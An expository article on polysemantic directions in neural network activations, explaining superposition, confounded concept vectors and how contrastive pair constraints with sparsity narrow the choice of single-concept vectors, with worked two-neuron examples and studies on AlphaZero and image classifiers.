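# Polysemantic directions in neural networks and the use of contrastive constraints to recover single-concept vectors

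## Activations, directions and polysemanticity

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a chess position, into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. Researchers who want to know what a network has learned search these lists for concepts, which are properties of inputs such as "the text is French" or "a bishop is present". They usually look for a direction, a list of weights that gives inputs with the concept a higher score than inputs without it. A direction is polysemantic when its score responds to two or more distinct concepts, so a high score doesn't show which one is present. One remedy is to require the direction to score many examples of the concept above matched counterexamples, and to prefer, among the directions that pass, one with few non-zero weights. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) used this remedy in *Bridging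 the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* to search for new chess concepts in AlphaZero, which had learned the game by playing against itself.

### Activation vectors and concept scores

The numbers that a layer produces for one input form its activation vector, z. Each number is the output of one neuron, so z is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, called the activation space. This space would be a plane for a layer with two neurons, but real layers have far more. In the main AlphaZero layer that Schut and colleagues searched, z has 16,384 entries for each chess position.

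A second vector v, with one weight per neuron, turns z into a single score through the dot product: multiply each entry of z by the matching entry of v and add up the results, so that v·z = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … . A higher score is supposed to mean more of the concept. This presupposes that the network encodes concepts linearly, which is to say that an activation vector is roughly a sum in which each concept contributes its own fixed direction d, scaled by the strength s of that concept in the input:

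z ≈ s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + …

Suppose a layer has only two neurons and encodes two concepts, "French" along d₁ = (1, 0) and "formal" along d₂ = (0.6, 0.8). A French business letter (French 2, formal 1) gives the activation z = 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8). A casual French note (French 1, formal 0) gives (1, 0), and an English legal notice (French 0, formal 3) gives (1.8, 2.4).

The linearity assumption holds better for some concepts than for others. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which networks encode every concept as a direction, from a weak version, in which they encode some concepts this way. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which is a counterexample to the strong version. The weak version is a safe claim but hard to refute. The survey also describes a case in which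 the result depended on how the researchers defined the concept. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers distinguished black discs from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but they distinguished "my disc" from "your disc" with 99% accuracy. Schut and colleagues call linearity a strong assumption and accept that they may miss concepts that AlphaZero encodes in some other way.

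The word "linear" also covers several claims, and one can be true without the others. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) lists three: a simple classifier can read the concept from the activations, adding a direction to the activations steers the output, and the activations are an additive mixture of such directions. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) warns that the first does not guarantee a consistent direction for manipulating the concept. For example, a classifier may separate French from English accurately even though its vector is useless for making a model write French.

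### Reading a concept and writing it

In the two-neuron example, the network represents French in the layer along the direction d₁, but d₁ is unreliable for reading French out again. It gives the business letter a score of 2.6, although French is present there only at strength 2. It also gives the English legal notice a score of 1.8, which is higher than the casual French note's score of 1.

The reason is visible once the sum for z goes into the dot product:

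v·z ≈ s₁(v·d₁) + s₂(v·d₂) + …

Only the first term concerns French. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the rest cross-talk, and its size depends on how much v overlaps with the directions of the other concepts. To measure French alone, we therefore need a vector with v·d₁ = 1 and v·d₂ = 0. The vector (1, −0.75) meets both conditions. It gives the business letter a score of 2, the casual note 1 and the legal notice 0, which equal the strengths of French in the three texts.

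Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, express the same condition in terms of a signal and a distractor. An activation is the sum of a signal direction and an unwanted distractor direction, each scaled by its own strength, and the vector that recovers the signal must be perpendicular to the distractor. They call the direction that writes the signal into the activation the encoding direction, and the vector that reads it out the decoding direction. These two have to differ because the signal and distractor directions overlap; if those were perpendicular, one vector could serve both purposes.

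Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its output. The vector (1, −0.75) works well for reading French from the activations but poorly for steering. It is about 1.56 × d₁ − 0.94 × d₂, so steering with it adds 1.56 units of French but also removes 0.94 units of formality. Steering with d₁ adds French without changing formality.

Trained networks show the same split. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) planted known concepts in images, such as a timestamp printed over photographs of skin lesions. They compared a network's activations for the same picture with and without the concept to find the concept's true direction. The weights of a linear classifier separated the two groups of images better, but the difference in means (the average activation on positive examples minus the average on negative ones) was closer to the true direction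 at every convolutional layer they tested. Like (1, −0.75), the classifier's weights were tilted away from the concept's own direction to avoid distractors.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found a similar gap in three language models. They built a continuous range of vectors, from one that corrects for the spread of examples within each class to the plain difference in means, and tested each as a detector and as a steering vector. To keep a vector from scoring better only because it was applied more strongly, they compared the vectors at strengths that had the same side effect, measured as the change in the model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences. At the main layer tested, the best steering vector for both truthfulness and sentiment differed from the best detector in all three models and was closer to the difference in means.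 This ordering held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

Even a vector that reads a concept perfectly shows only that the concept is readable from a layer. Lee and colleagues point out that whether later layers use the concept is a separate question, which only an intervention can test.

### Polysemantic neurons and directions

Researchers first observed polysemanticity in single neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as polysemantic if inputs for each of two distinct concepts activate it strongly, and if intervening on those activations affects the model's behaviour with respect to both concepts. The first neuron in the example meets the first condition, since its output is the strength of French plus 0.6 times the strength of formality. The second neuron responds only to formality.

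A neuron corresponds to the direction with a weight of 1 on that neuron and 0 on all others, so the definition extends to any vector. A direction v is polysemantic if v·d differs appreciably from zero for more than one concept. By this definition, the writing direction for French is polysemantic because its score also responds to formality, while (1, −0.75) is a single-concept vector. The definition applies to reading concepts from activations. A vector that detects only one concept can still change several when used for steering, so a claim about "the" concept vector in one use may not hold in the other.

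Neurons can also be polysemantic when concepts don't overlap. Shi and colleagues give the example of two perpendicular concept directions at 45° to the neuron axes. Both neurons respond to both concepts, but projecting activations onto either concept direction isolates that concept, because the mixing comes from the choice of coordinates. Superposition, in which a layer encodes more concepts than it has dimensions, is a harder case because there may be no vector perpendicular to all the unwanted directions.

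Inspecting the inputs that score highest on a vector is a common but weak way to decide what the vector responds to. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which the top-scoring inputs for random directions formed coherent patterns about as often as those for trained neurons.

### Mixtures and compound concepts

Some neurons in vision models fire for poetry and for dice. A category containing just those two things has no use, so it is natural to call such a neuron a mixture. Other combinations make sense as a single category. When Schut and colleagues tested their method on concepts with known labels, vectors for individual chess pieces did somewhat worse in the part of AlphaZero that estimates who is winning. They speculated that this part encodes the presence of "light pieces" (bishops and knights) and no longer encodes bishops separately. Bishops and knights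 are worth about the same, so a network that has to reduce a position to one number could well treat them alike. "Light pieces" is then a compound concept, whose parts belong together for the task.

The two cases are easy to tell apart at the extremes but hard in between, partly because the answer depends on the level of description and the observer's vocabulary. A neuron that responds to cats and dogs has one meaning for someone who sorts animals into pets and livestock, but two for someone who sorts them by species. Barez and colleagues count any distinct unit of information that recurs across contexts as a concept, whether or not people have a word for it. Someone who had never heard of entropy might find a direction whose activation rises when a gas gets hotter and when two different gases mix, and conclude that it was polysemantic, even though it tracked a single quantity.

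A neuron can also look polysemantic because it responds to a word with several senses. One that fires on "bank" in texts about money and in texts about rivers looks like a mixture of finance and geography, but it may be responding to the word itself. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examined neurons in the language model GPT-2 that respond to particular word forms, a kind that standard measures flag as polysemantic. About 67% of them responded regardless of the word's sense, and 0.1% were selective for one sense.

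"One concept" therefore has meaning only relative to a chosen target and level of detail. A vector for light pieces is correct if the target is "light pieces" but wrong if the target is "bishop", because it gives a high score to a position that has knights and no bishops. Users of a method that returns single-concept vectors need a way to specify which target they want, and the examples are the obvious way to do so.

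### What a mixed vector costs, and why examples leave it open

A mixed vector causes errors both as a detector and as a steering vector. As a detector, it can give high scores to text that lacks the intended concept. A filter for French text that uses d₁ would score the English legal notice above the casual French note. As a steering vector, it changes the model's output in unintended ways. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports an example from a study of conflicting instructions, such as one to answer in a structured data format and another to answer in plain text. The vector that best separated the examples also caused refusals and repetition. It scored 0.156 on the study's measure of successful steering, compared with 0.530 for an average of four separately trained classifiers.

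There are two families of methods for recovering single-concept vectors. Supervised methods start from contrastive pairs, which are two inputs chosen so that the target concept is present in the first and absent, or weaker, in the second. For the concept "French", a pair could be the same sentence in French and in English. Subtracting the second input's activation from the first's gives a difference vector, Δ, in which everything the two inputs share cancels out. A concept vector v should satisfy v·Δ ≥ 0.

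A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels to rebuild each activation vector from a few entries in a large learned dictionary of directions, in the hope that each entry will represent one concept. It yields thousands of candidates at once, but according to Barez and colleagues, many of these may be illusory or play no causal part in the model's behaviour. Good scores on the usual tests do not rule this out. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several of these tests. The dictionary also may not contain an entry for the concept a researcher wants, at the level of detail they want.

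Pairs let the user specify the target concept, but the two texts in a pair rarely differ in that concept alone. For example, a French text might have French at 2 and formality at 2, while the English text paired with it has French at 0 and formality at 1. The difference vector is then Δ = 2 × d₁ + 1 × d₂ = (2.6, 0.8). The clean reading vector (1, −0.75) gives Δ a score of 2, the writing direction d₁ gives it 2.6, and the formality direction d₂ gives it 2.2. All three scores are positive, so all three vectors correctly rank the French text first, as does every other vector within 90° of Δ. In a layer with thousands of neurons, a few hundred pairs leave far more freedom in the choice of vector than this one pair does in two dimensions.

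The ambiguity remains even after observing how a vector changes a model's output. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) tested steering for five traits in two language models and found that many geometrically distinct vectors produced equivalent behaviour. The vectors changed the models' behaviour as intended, but this was not evidence that any one of them represented the trait. The study did not test whether further requirements, such as sparsity, would narrow the choice. If many vectors fit the same examples, and many of those also steer the model as intended, then finding the one that responds to a single concept requires another criterion.

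## Why one direction mixes several concepts

The source of the mixing determines which further criterion helps. A network may encode several concepts along overlapping directions, so that even a carefully chosen vector responds to more than one. If the examples used to estimate the vector differ in more than the target concept, the vector will also mix concepts, even if the network represents them separately.

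### More concepts than dimensions

In the two-neuron example, the vector (1, −0.75) could isolate French because the layer had as many neurons as concepts. Suppose the layer also encodes "humorous" along d₃ = (0, 1). The vector (1, −0.75) gives humour a score of −0.75, so a funny French text scores lower than a dry one. For v to give both formality and humour a score of zero, it would have to be perpendicular to (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). The only such vector in the plane is (0, 0), which gives every text a score of zero, so this layer has no single-concept vector for French. When a layer encodes more concepts than it has dimensions, as in superposition, at least some concepts have no single-concept vector.

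Researchers had already speculated that networks use superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) demonstrated it in networks small enough to analyse completely. Each network receives a list of concept strengths s₁, s₂, … and compresses it into a shorter activation vector z = s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + …, where dᵢ is the direction for concept i. It estimates each strength from z as ReLU(dᵢ·z + bᵢ), where bᵢ is a constant and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the directions and constants to make the estimates accurate, and errors on important concepts count for more.

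The result depended on how often the concepts were present. With five concepts and two dimensions, a network whose inputs usually contained every concept gave perpendicular directions to the two most important and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent from 80% of inputs, the network kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

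Elhage and colleagues explain this as a balance between two terms in the training error. Representing a concept reduces the error, but overlap between its direction and the others increases it. Without the ReLU, the reduction from an additional concept never outweighs the increase from overlap, so the network represents no more concepts than it has dimensions. The ReLU turns negative cross-talk into zero, so some of the overlap adds no error.

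Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two concepts share one dimension with d₁ = 1 and d₂ = −1. Each concept is present at strength 1 with probability p, independently of the other, and z = s₁ − s₂. The network estimates the first concept as ReLU(z) and the second as ReLU(−z). Both estimates are correct unless both concepts are present, when z is 0, just as it is when neither is present. Both estimates are then wrong, and since this happens with probability p², the expected error is 2p². If the network instead reserves the dimension for the first concept and always treats the second as absent, its expected error is p. Sharing therefore gives a lower expected error whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.1, the expected error is 0.02 with sharing and 0.1 without it.

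A concept vector applies no ReLU, so its score is a multiple of s₁ − s₂. The second concept lowers this score, and rescaling the vector doesn't remove the effect. The best linear estimate of s₁ explains only half its variance, however rare the concepts are. The network can therefore use a concept accurately even though no vector isolates it, and a weak linear score isn't evidence that the concept is missing.

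In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart and the rest are 144° apart. If all the directions have length 1 and an input contains only one concept, at full strength, scoring with d₁ gives 1 for the first concept, about 0.31 for either of its neighbours, and about −0.81 for either of the other two. Choosing v perpendicular to one of the four unwanted directions would remove that concept from the score, but the other three would still affect it.

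Real layers have far more dimensions, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension. Individual overlaps can then be tiny. For 10,000 directions of length 1 in 1,000 dimensions, a bound that Shi and colleagues review only guarantees that some pair has a dot product of at least 0.03 in absolute value. But a vector picks up cross-talk from every other concept present. If 20 other concepts are present at strength 1, and the overlaps are all about 0.03 with random signs, the cross-talk is typically about 0.13, which is small compared with the target concept's score of 1. If 2,000 are present, it is typically about 1.3, which is larger than the target's score, so superposition works only if few concepts are present at a time.

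This limits linear reading even in a layer designed for it. According to Shi and colleagues, a fixed set of reading vectors can recover every combination of up to k concepts within a given error only if the number of dimensions grows almost in proportion to k². A procedure that searches for the few concepts whose directions add up to the observed activation needs a number of dimensions roughly proportional to k. Both figures omit logarithmic factors. Reading a concept with a single vector therefore gives up the accuracy that such a search could provide.

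Superposition need not affect all concepts in a layer equally. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) divides a layer's dimensions among concepts, with each concept receiving between zero and one dimension. In the pentagon, each concept receives two fifths of a dimension. In the paper's model, many concepts received either a whole dimension or nothing, depending on how much they affected the training error. An important concept may therefore have a clean direction in a layer where less important concepts share theirs.

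### Concepts that occur together

The pentagon and the opposite pairs arise when concepts occur independently of each other, but real concepts are correlated. For example, texts that mention December are more likely than others to mention Christmas. Elhage and colleagues also tested pairs of concepts that were always present or absent together. Their networks gave the two concepts in a pair perpendicular directions if there was room and placed them side by side if there wasn't. Sometimes a pair collapsed, meaning the network encoded only the sum of the two concepts, so the layer no longer held the information needed to tell them apart. With three such pairs in two dimensions, no pair collapsed when its concepts were present in less than about 5% of inputs, but all three collapsed when their concepts were present in between about 25% and 50% of inputs.

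In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network on real text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a stretch of 20 lines or paragraphs from Wikipedia. When the network had 200 dimensions, the directions for words on similar subjects clustered together. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but returned when training penalised large weights. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle, and seasonal words such as "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards the months in which they usually occur.

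These clusters changed the earlier account, in which interference was noise that the network had to filter out. In Prieto and colleagues' networks, the presence of "December" raises the estimate for "Christmas", which makes it more accurate on average because the words often appear together. But the same overlap contaminates a vector meant to represent Christmas alone. The concepts most likely to contaminate a vector are therefore related ones, which are harder to notice than an odd pairing such as poetry and dice.

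*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) proposes a measure that accounts for such patterns. It multiplies the overlap between two directions by the average product of their strengths, so a large overlap counts for little if the two are rarely active together. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) likewise traces polysemantic entries in sparse autoencoders to concepts that often occur together. For a detector, however, an overlap can matter even if the concepts never occur together. For example, a text that mentions December but not Christmas still gets a raised score from the Christmas vector.

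### Sharing by accident

A network might put two concepts on one neuron because it lacks room, but Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that this also happens in networks with enough neurons for every concept. They call the second case incidental polysemanticity because it results from the random weights that training starts with.

Their network resembles that of Elhage and colleagues, with an added penalty on the sum of the absolute values of each direction's entries. Each concept starts with small random weights on all the neurons. Training strengthens large weights more than small ones, while the penalty shrinks them all by the same amount. The largest weight therefore grows while the others shrink, until a single neuron represents the concept.

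Two concepts sometimes have their largest weight on the same neuron. If the weights have the same sign, the concepts interfere, and the neuron ends up representing only the one with the larger weight. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU sets the negative interference to zero, so training doesn't separate the concepts and the neuron continues to represent both.

The expected number of shared neurons depends on the number of concept pairs, which is n(n − 1)/2 for n concepts. In a layer with m neurons, a given pair has a 1/m chance of landing on the same neuron and, if it does, a 1/2 chance of having opposite signs there. This gives about n²/(4m) shared neurons. For 256 concepts, the formula predicts about 64 shared neurons in a layer of 256 and about 4 in a layer of 4,096. Experiments with layers in this range closely matched the formula.

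Sharing a neuron can be as harmful in practice as superposition. If two concepts share one neuron with opposite signs, then d₂ = −d₁, and every vector that responds to one also responds to the other, even if thousands of other neurons in the layer are idle. However, the experiment favoured sharing because each training input contained just one concept. The network never had to represent two concepts on the same neuron at once, so sharing did not hurt its performance. If the concepts often occurred together, sharing would cause errors, and training would favour separating them.

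Shi and colleagues report that no one has yet measured how much superposition, accidents of training and the choice of coordinates each contribute to the mixing of concepts in a trained model. Four years earlier, Elhage and colleagues were unsure what would generalise from their small networks to real ones.

### Confounding concepts in the examples

Even if a network gives every concept its own perpendicular direction, a vector estimated from examples can mix concepts. When the vector is a difference in means, we can calculate exactly how much of each concept it contains.

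Each activation is approximately s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + …, and the directions are the same for every input. The average activation over the positive examples is therefore the same sum, with each strength replaced by its average over those examples:

mean of z over positives ≈ s̄₁⁺d₁ + s̄₂⁺d₂ + …

The negative examples have their own averages:

mean of z over negatives ≈ s̄₁⁻d₁ + s̄₂⁻d₂ + …

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the concept vector:

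v ≈ (s̄₁⁺ − s̄₁⁻)d₁ + (s̄₂⁺ − s̄₂⁻)d₂ + …

The vector weights every concept by its mean presence in the positive examples minus its mean presence in the negative examples, whether or not it is the concept the researcher had in mind.

For example, suppose that all the positive examples are French and none of the negatives are, so French has a weight of 1. The positives come from official documents and the negatives from mixed sources, so 80% of the positives are formal but only 30% of the negatives are. If formality has strength 1 wherever it is present, its weight is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and v = d₁ + 0.5 × d₂. Formality is a confounding concept, meaning a non-target concept that also differs between the two sets. A concept that occurs in 60% of both sets has a weight of zero, and one that is more common in the negatives has a negative weight.

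Collecting more examples from the same sources leaves the weight at 0.5 and reduces only the imbalances that arise by chance. Suppose an unrelated concept occurs in half of all texts. With 20 texts in each set, its frequency typically differs between the sets by about 16 percentage points, and with 2,000 texts in each, by about 1.6 points. Arranging the examples in contrastive pairs doesn't change the result either, since the average of the difference vectors Δ is still v. Pairs help only if their two members match in formality.

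### The experiments with red triangles

*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) studies such mixtures in image classifiers using concept activation vectors. Each vector consists of the weights of a linear classifier that separates a network's activations on positive examples of a concept from those on negative examples. The researchers call a vector entangled with a second concept if it also gives higher scores to images of that concept than to images without it.

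Testing for entanglement requires knowing how the concepts are related, so Nicolson and colleagues generated their own image dataset, named Elements. Each image contains four objects, each with a colour, a shape and a texture. They trained networks on three versions of a simple set with three colours and four shapes. In the first version, every combination was equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red, but triangles could also be green or blue. In the third, all red objects were triangles and all triangles were red.

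They then trained 30 vectors per concept and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The "red" and "triangle" vectors had no positive similarity in the first version and a small one in the second. In the third, they were nearly as similar to each other as the "red" vectors were to one another. The dot products with activations followed the same trend. In the first version, triangle images scored about the same as random images on the "red" vector. In the other two, red images and triangle images both scored above random images on both vectors.

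The formula for the difference in means may explain this. The example images obeyed the same restrictions as the training images, so in the second version all the positive examples for "red" were triangles. If the nine permitted combinations of colour and shape were equally common, a third of the objects in the negatives were triangles too. A difference in means would then contain "triangle" with a weight of about 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. A classifier can separate the two concepts better, because the negatives include green and blue triangles, so shape alone isn't enough to identify red. This may be why the similarity was small in the second version. In the third, no image could show red without a triangle, so neither the classifier nor the network had any basis for separating red from triangle.

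Entanglement can mislead people who use the vectors to explain a network's decisions. A common test counts the images of a class for which a small step along the concept vector would raise the network's output for that class. For the class "striped triangles", only the vectors for "stripes" and "triangle" scored high across several layers in the first version. In the second version, "red" did too, although colour is irrelevant to the class. Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that the network was using colour, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles. However, every red object in that version is a triangle, so a network could treat redness as extra evidence for a triangle without making a mistake.

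The experiments also showed mixing with a negative sign. Vectors for different colours tended to point away from each other, so the vector for "red" also meant "not green" and "not blue". Nicolson and colleagues think the networks themselves represent mutually exclusive concepts in opposing directions, because the presence of one makes the others less likely. Superposition doesn't explain the negative mixing, since the networks had more neurons than concepts and the concepts weren't rare.

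But the choice of negatives could produce the same pattern. Suppose the network encodes the three colours along perpendicular directions of equal length. The positives for "red" contain only red objects, and the negatives contain equal numbers of objects of each colour. In the difference-in-means vector for red, the red direction then has a weight of 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, and green and blue each have a weight of 0 − 1/3 = −1/3. The vectors for any two colours have a cosine similarity of −0.5, even though the network's own directions are perpendicular. With six colours, the same calculation gives −0.2. Nicolson and colleagues found weaker negative similarities in a version of Elements with six colours, which is consistent with both their explanation and this calculation. The calculation is only a guide for their vectors, because they came from classifiers instead of differences in means.

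The choice of negative images affects which concepts a vector contains. Nicolson and colleagues built vectors for medical concepts such as "regular vascular structures" and "irregular vascular structures" in a network trained to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer. With random images as negatives, the classifiers were only 50 to 65% accurate, so they switched to images in which an expert had marked the structures as absent. Accuracy rose to between 60 and 75%, but the vector for regular structures was now most similar to the one for irregular structures, which was supposed to be its opposite. Both sets of positives showed vascular structures and the shared negatives didn't, so both vectors probably contained "vascular structures are visible". A vector for regularity would require negatives that show irregular structures.

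Positive examples can bring in unwanted concepts too. In a network trained on everyday photographs, the vector for "sidewalk" was unexpectedly similar to the one for "hedge". Many of the example photographs of hedges also showed a path or a road.

### What better examples can remove

The two kinds of cause add up in a single score. If wᵢ is the weight with which concept i enters the vector, then the vector's response to an unwanted concept j is

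v·dⱼ = wⱼ(dⱼ·dⱼ) + the sum of wᵢ(dᵢ·dⱼ) over all other concepts i

The first term comes from confounding and disappears if the concept is equally common in the positives and the negatives. The remaining terms come from overlap between the network's directions.

In the two-neuron layer, the confounded vector d₁ + 0.5 × d₂ is (1.3, 0.4). It gives a formal English text of strength 1 a score of 1.1, close to the 1.3 it gives a casual French text. Confounding accounts for 0.5 of the 1.1, and overlap for the other 0.6. Adding formal English texts to the negatives until both sets are equally formal removes the 0.5. The vector is then d₁, the writing direction for French, which still gives the formal English text a score of 0.6.

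The negatives can also be made more formal than the positives. If formality is 60 percentage points more common in the negatives, the vector becomes d₁ − 0.6 × d₂ = (0.64, −0.48), which is a multiple of the clean reading vector (1, −0.75), so the imbalance in the examples exactly offsets the overlap between the directions. This works only because the layer has a clean reading vector. Once humour is present as a third concept, no choice of examples can produce a single-concept vector for French, because the examples only determine the weights wᵢ, and every combination of the three directions lies in the same plane, which no longer contains a clean reading vector for French.

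Changing the examples sometimes shows that the mixing comes from the network. In the melanoma study, the vector for "dark borders" responded mainly to the top of the image. Nicolson and colleagues suspected that too many of their examples had the border there, so they flipped the images at random and trained new vectors. The classifiers became more accurate, which suggests the examples had been biased. But in some layers the vectors still responded mainly to the top, apparently because the network itself encodes dark borders unevenly.

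Balancing is also impossible if the concepts always occur together in the dataset. The third version of Elements, for example, has no red squares. An image from outside that version could show one, but a network trained only on images where every red shape is a triangle may have no separate direction for red.

If the examples are balanced and the directions still overlap, the remaining option is to adjust the vector itself, as repairs of difference-in-means vectors in language models do. Under superposition, this cannot work completely for every concept. If a concept's direction is a combination of the other concepts' directions, as French is once humour is present, any vector orthogonal to all the others is orthogonal to that concept too. A vector for such a concept can still be orthogonal to the unwanted concepts likely to appear in its intended inputs, as long as the target's direction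 isn't a combination of theirs alone.

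## How contrastive constraints shrink the set of possible vectors

A difference in means averages over all the pairs, so a few unusual pairs barely affect it. Suppose that in 99 pairs the first text scores 1 higher than the second on both French and formality, while in the hundredth it scores 1 higher on French but 2 lower on formality. The average difference is d₁ + 0.97 × d₂, which contains almost as much formality as French and ranks the hundredth pair incorrectly. Contrastive constraints make each pair a separate condition, so they rule out a vector that misranks the hundredth pair even if it ranks the other 99 correctly.

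### From half-spaces to a cone

The constraint v·Δ ≥ 0 keeps half of the space: the vectors on Δ's side of a boundary, and the boundary itself. The boundary is made up of the vectors perpendicular to Δ. It is a line through the origin in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane in general.

When several constraints apply, the possible vectors are those in the region where all the half-spaces overlap. The French and English texts from the earlier example gave Δ = (2.6, 0.8), which leaves a 180° range of directions. A second constraint requires a casual French note (French 1, formal 0) to score higher than a formal English letter (French 0, formal 1). The difference vector for this pair is d₁ − d₂ = (0.4, −0.8), and the two constraints together leave a range of about 99°. This range still includes the writing direction d₁ and the clean reading vector (1, −0.75). It excludes the formality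 direction d₂, which satisfied the original constraint but gives the new pair a score of −0.4.

The remaining set is a convex cone: if v and w belong to it, so does av + bw for any a and b that aren't negative. This follows from the dot product, because

(av + bw)·Δ = a(v·Δ) + b(w·Δ),

and neither term on the right is negative. In particular, multiplying a vector by a positive number never takes it out of the cone, so the constraints restrict only its direction.

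The cone also contains the zero vector, which satisfies every constraint but detects nothing. A method must exclude it with another condition, such as a fixed margin, v·Δ ≥ 1. In *One-Bit Compressed Sensing by Linear Programming*, Plan and Vershynin (2011) study how to recover an unknown vector from the signs of its dot products with random vectors, and they exclude zero by fixing the sum of the scores. A margin hardly narrows the choice of direction, because any vector that scores every pair above zero can be scaled up to meet it.

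### A small solution set and a sparse vector

Schut and colleagues contrasted AlphaZero's preferred line of play with several inferior ones to "further reduce the solution space", which they expected to make a polysemantic vector less likely. They then chose the vector with the smallest L1 norm among those that remained. "Sparse" could mean that the first step left few possible vectors or that the second chose a vector with few non-zero entries, and neither implies the other.

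A single constraint in 16,384 dimensions leaves half of the space as solutions. For every neuron, these include a vector whose only non-zero entry is on that neuron, because a weight of either 1 or −1 there will satisfy the constraint. By contrast, the difference vectors (1, −0.9) and (−0.9, 1) leave only about 6° of directions in the plane, all close to the diagonal, so the only solution with a zero entry is the zero vector.

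Adding a constraint can only remove candidates, so the sparsest vector in the set either stays the same or is replaced by one that is no sparser. If a new pair eliminates a sparse vector that mixes concepts, its replacement may well have more non-zero entries, and this isn't a sign that the pair was bad.

### Why mixtures survive

In the two-neuron layer, u₁ = (1, −0.75) measures only French and u₂ = (0, 1.25) measures only formality. For any pair, u₁·Δ is therefore the difference in French between the two texts, and u₂·Δ is the difference in formality. A vector v = a·u₁ + b·u₂ mixes the two measurements.

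In the original pair, French differs by 2 and formality by 1, so v·Δ = 2a + b, which is positive whenever a and b are positive. The same holds for any pair in which both concepts rise. A vector with a = 1 and b = 100 therefore satisfies these constraints, as the single-concept vector does, and adding more pairs of this kind would not rule it out. If two concept vectors satisfy every constraint, so does every positive mixture of them, because the solution set is a convex cone.

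A new pair can therefore limit the share of formality only if formality moves the other way. Suppose we rank a casual French note (French 1, formal 0) above an English legal notice (French 0, formal 2). Then u₁·Δ = 1 and u₂·Δ = −2, so the constraint becomes

a − 2b ≥ 0, or b/a ≤ 1/2.

This excludes pure formality, but it only limits how much formality can be mixed into the vector. The vector u₁ + 0.5 × u₂ still satisfies the constraint, since it gives both texts a score of 1. A legal notice with formality 3 would score 1.5 on it and rank above the French note.

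In general, if the target concept rises by f and the confounding concept falls by g, the pair requires b/a ≤ f/g. The pair with the lowest cap sets the upper limit. Pairs in which both concepts rise set only a lower limit, which stops v from penalising formality too heavily. The original pair requires 2a + b ≥ 0, so b/a can't fall below −2. Together the two pairs allow any value of b/a from −2 to 1/2. The clean value, zero, is permitted as long as French rises in every pair.

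The cap is weakest for concepts that are simply present or absent. If French and formality can each only have strength 0 or 1, the most useful pair ranks a casual French text above a formal English one, which gives f = g = 1 and a cap of 1. A vector with almost as much formality as French can therefore rank every possible pair correctly. Plan and Vershynin give an example with the same limit, in which every entry of the random vectors is 1 or −1. The vectors (1, 0, 0, …) and (1, ½, 0, …) then always give dot products with the same sign, so no number of measurements can tell them apart. In such cases, choosing between the pure vector and the mixture requires a criterion other than ranking, such as sparsity.

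### Redundant and informative pairs

A pair is redundant if its difference vector is a sum of earlier ones with non-negative weights. Suppose we already have the original pair, with differences of 2 in French and 1 in formality, and the pair with differences of 1 and −2. A new pair with differences of 3 and −1 is the sum of these, so every vector that satisfies the first two constraints also satisfies the third. Farkas's lemma, a standard result on linear inequalities, shows that only such pairs are completely redundant.

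A contrastive pair that nearly duplicates an earlier one rules out few additional directions. If the angle between two pairs' difference vectors is θ, the second constraint removes a fraction θ/180° of the directions that satisfy the first. A paraphrase whose difference vector is 5° from the original pair's removes about 3% of those directions, whereas a pair at 90° removes half.

A constraint can rule out many directions without reducing how much of a particular confounding concept the remaining ones can contain. For example, two equally formal texts on different subjects may give a difference vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones. This pair halves the solution set, but it doesn't limit how much formality can be mixed with French, because both texts are equally formal.

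Adding random pairs lowers the cap slowly. Suppose French always differs by 1, while the difference in formality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Among 100 pairs, the largest fall in formality is typically about 2.5, which gives a cap of 0.4. Among 10,000 pairs, it is about 3.9, which gives a cap of 0.26. A single pair chosen because formality falls by 10 lowers the cap to 0.1.

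A contrastive constraint requires a pair in which one concept increases while the other decreases. No such pair existed for "red" and "triangle" in the third version of the Elements dataset, because the two always occurred together.

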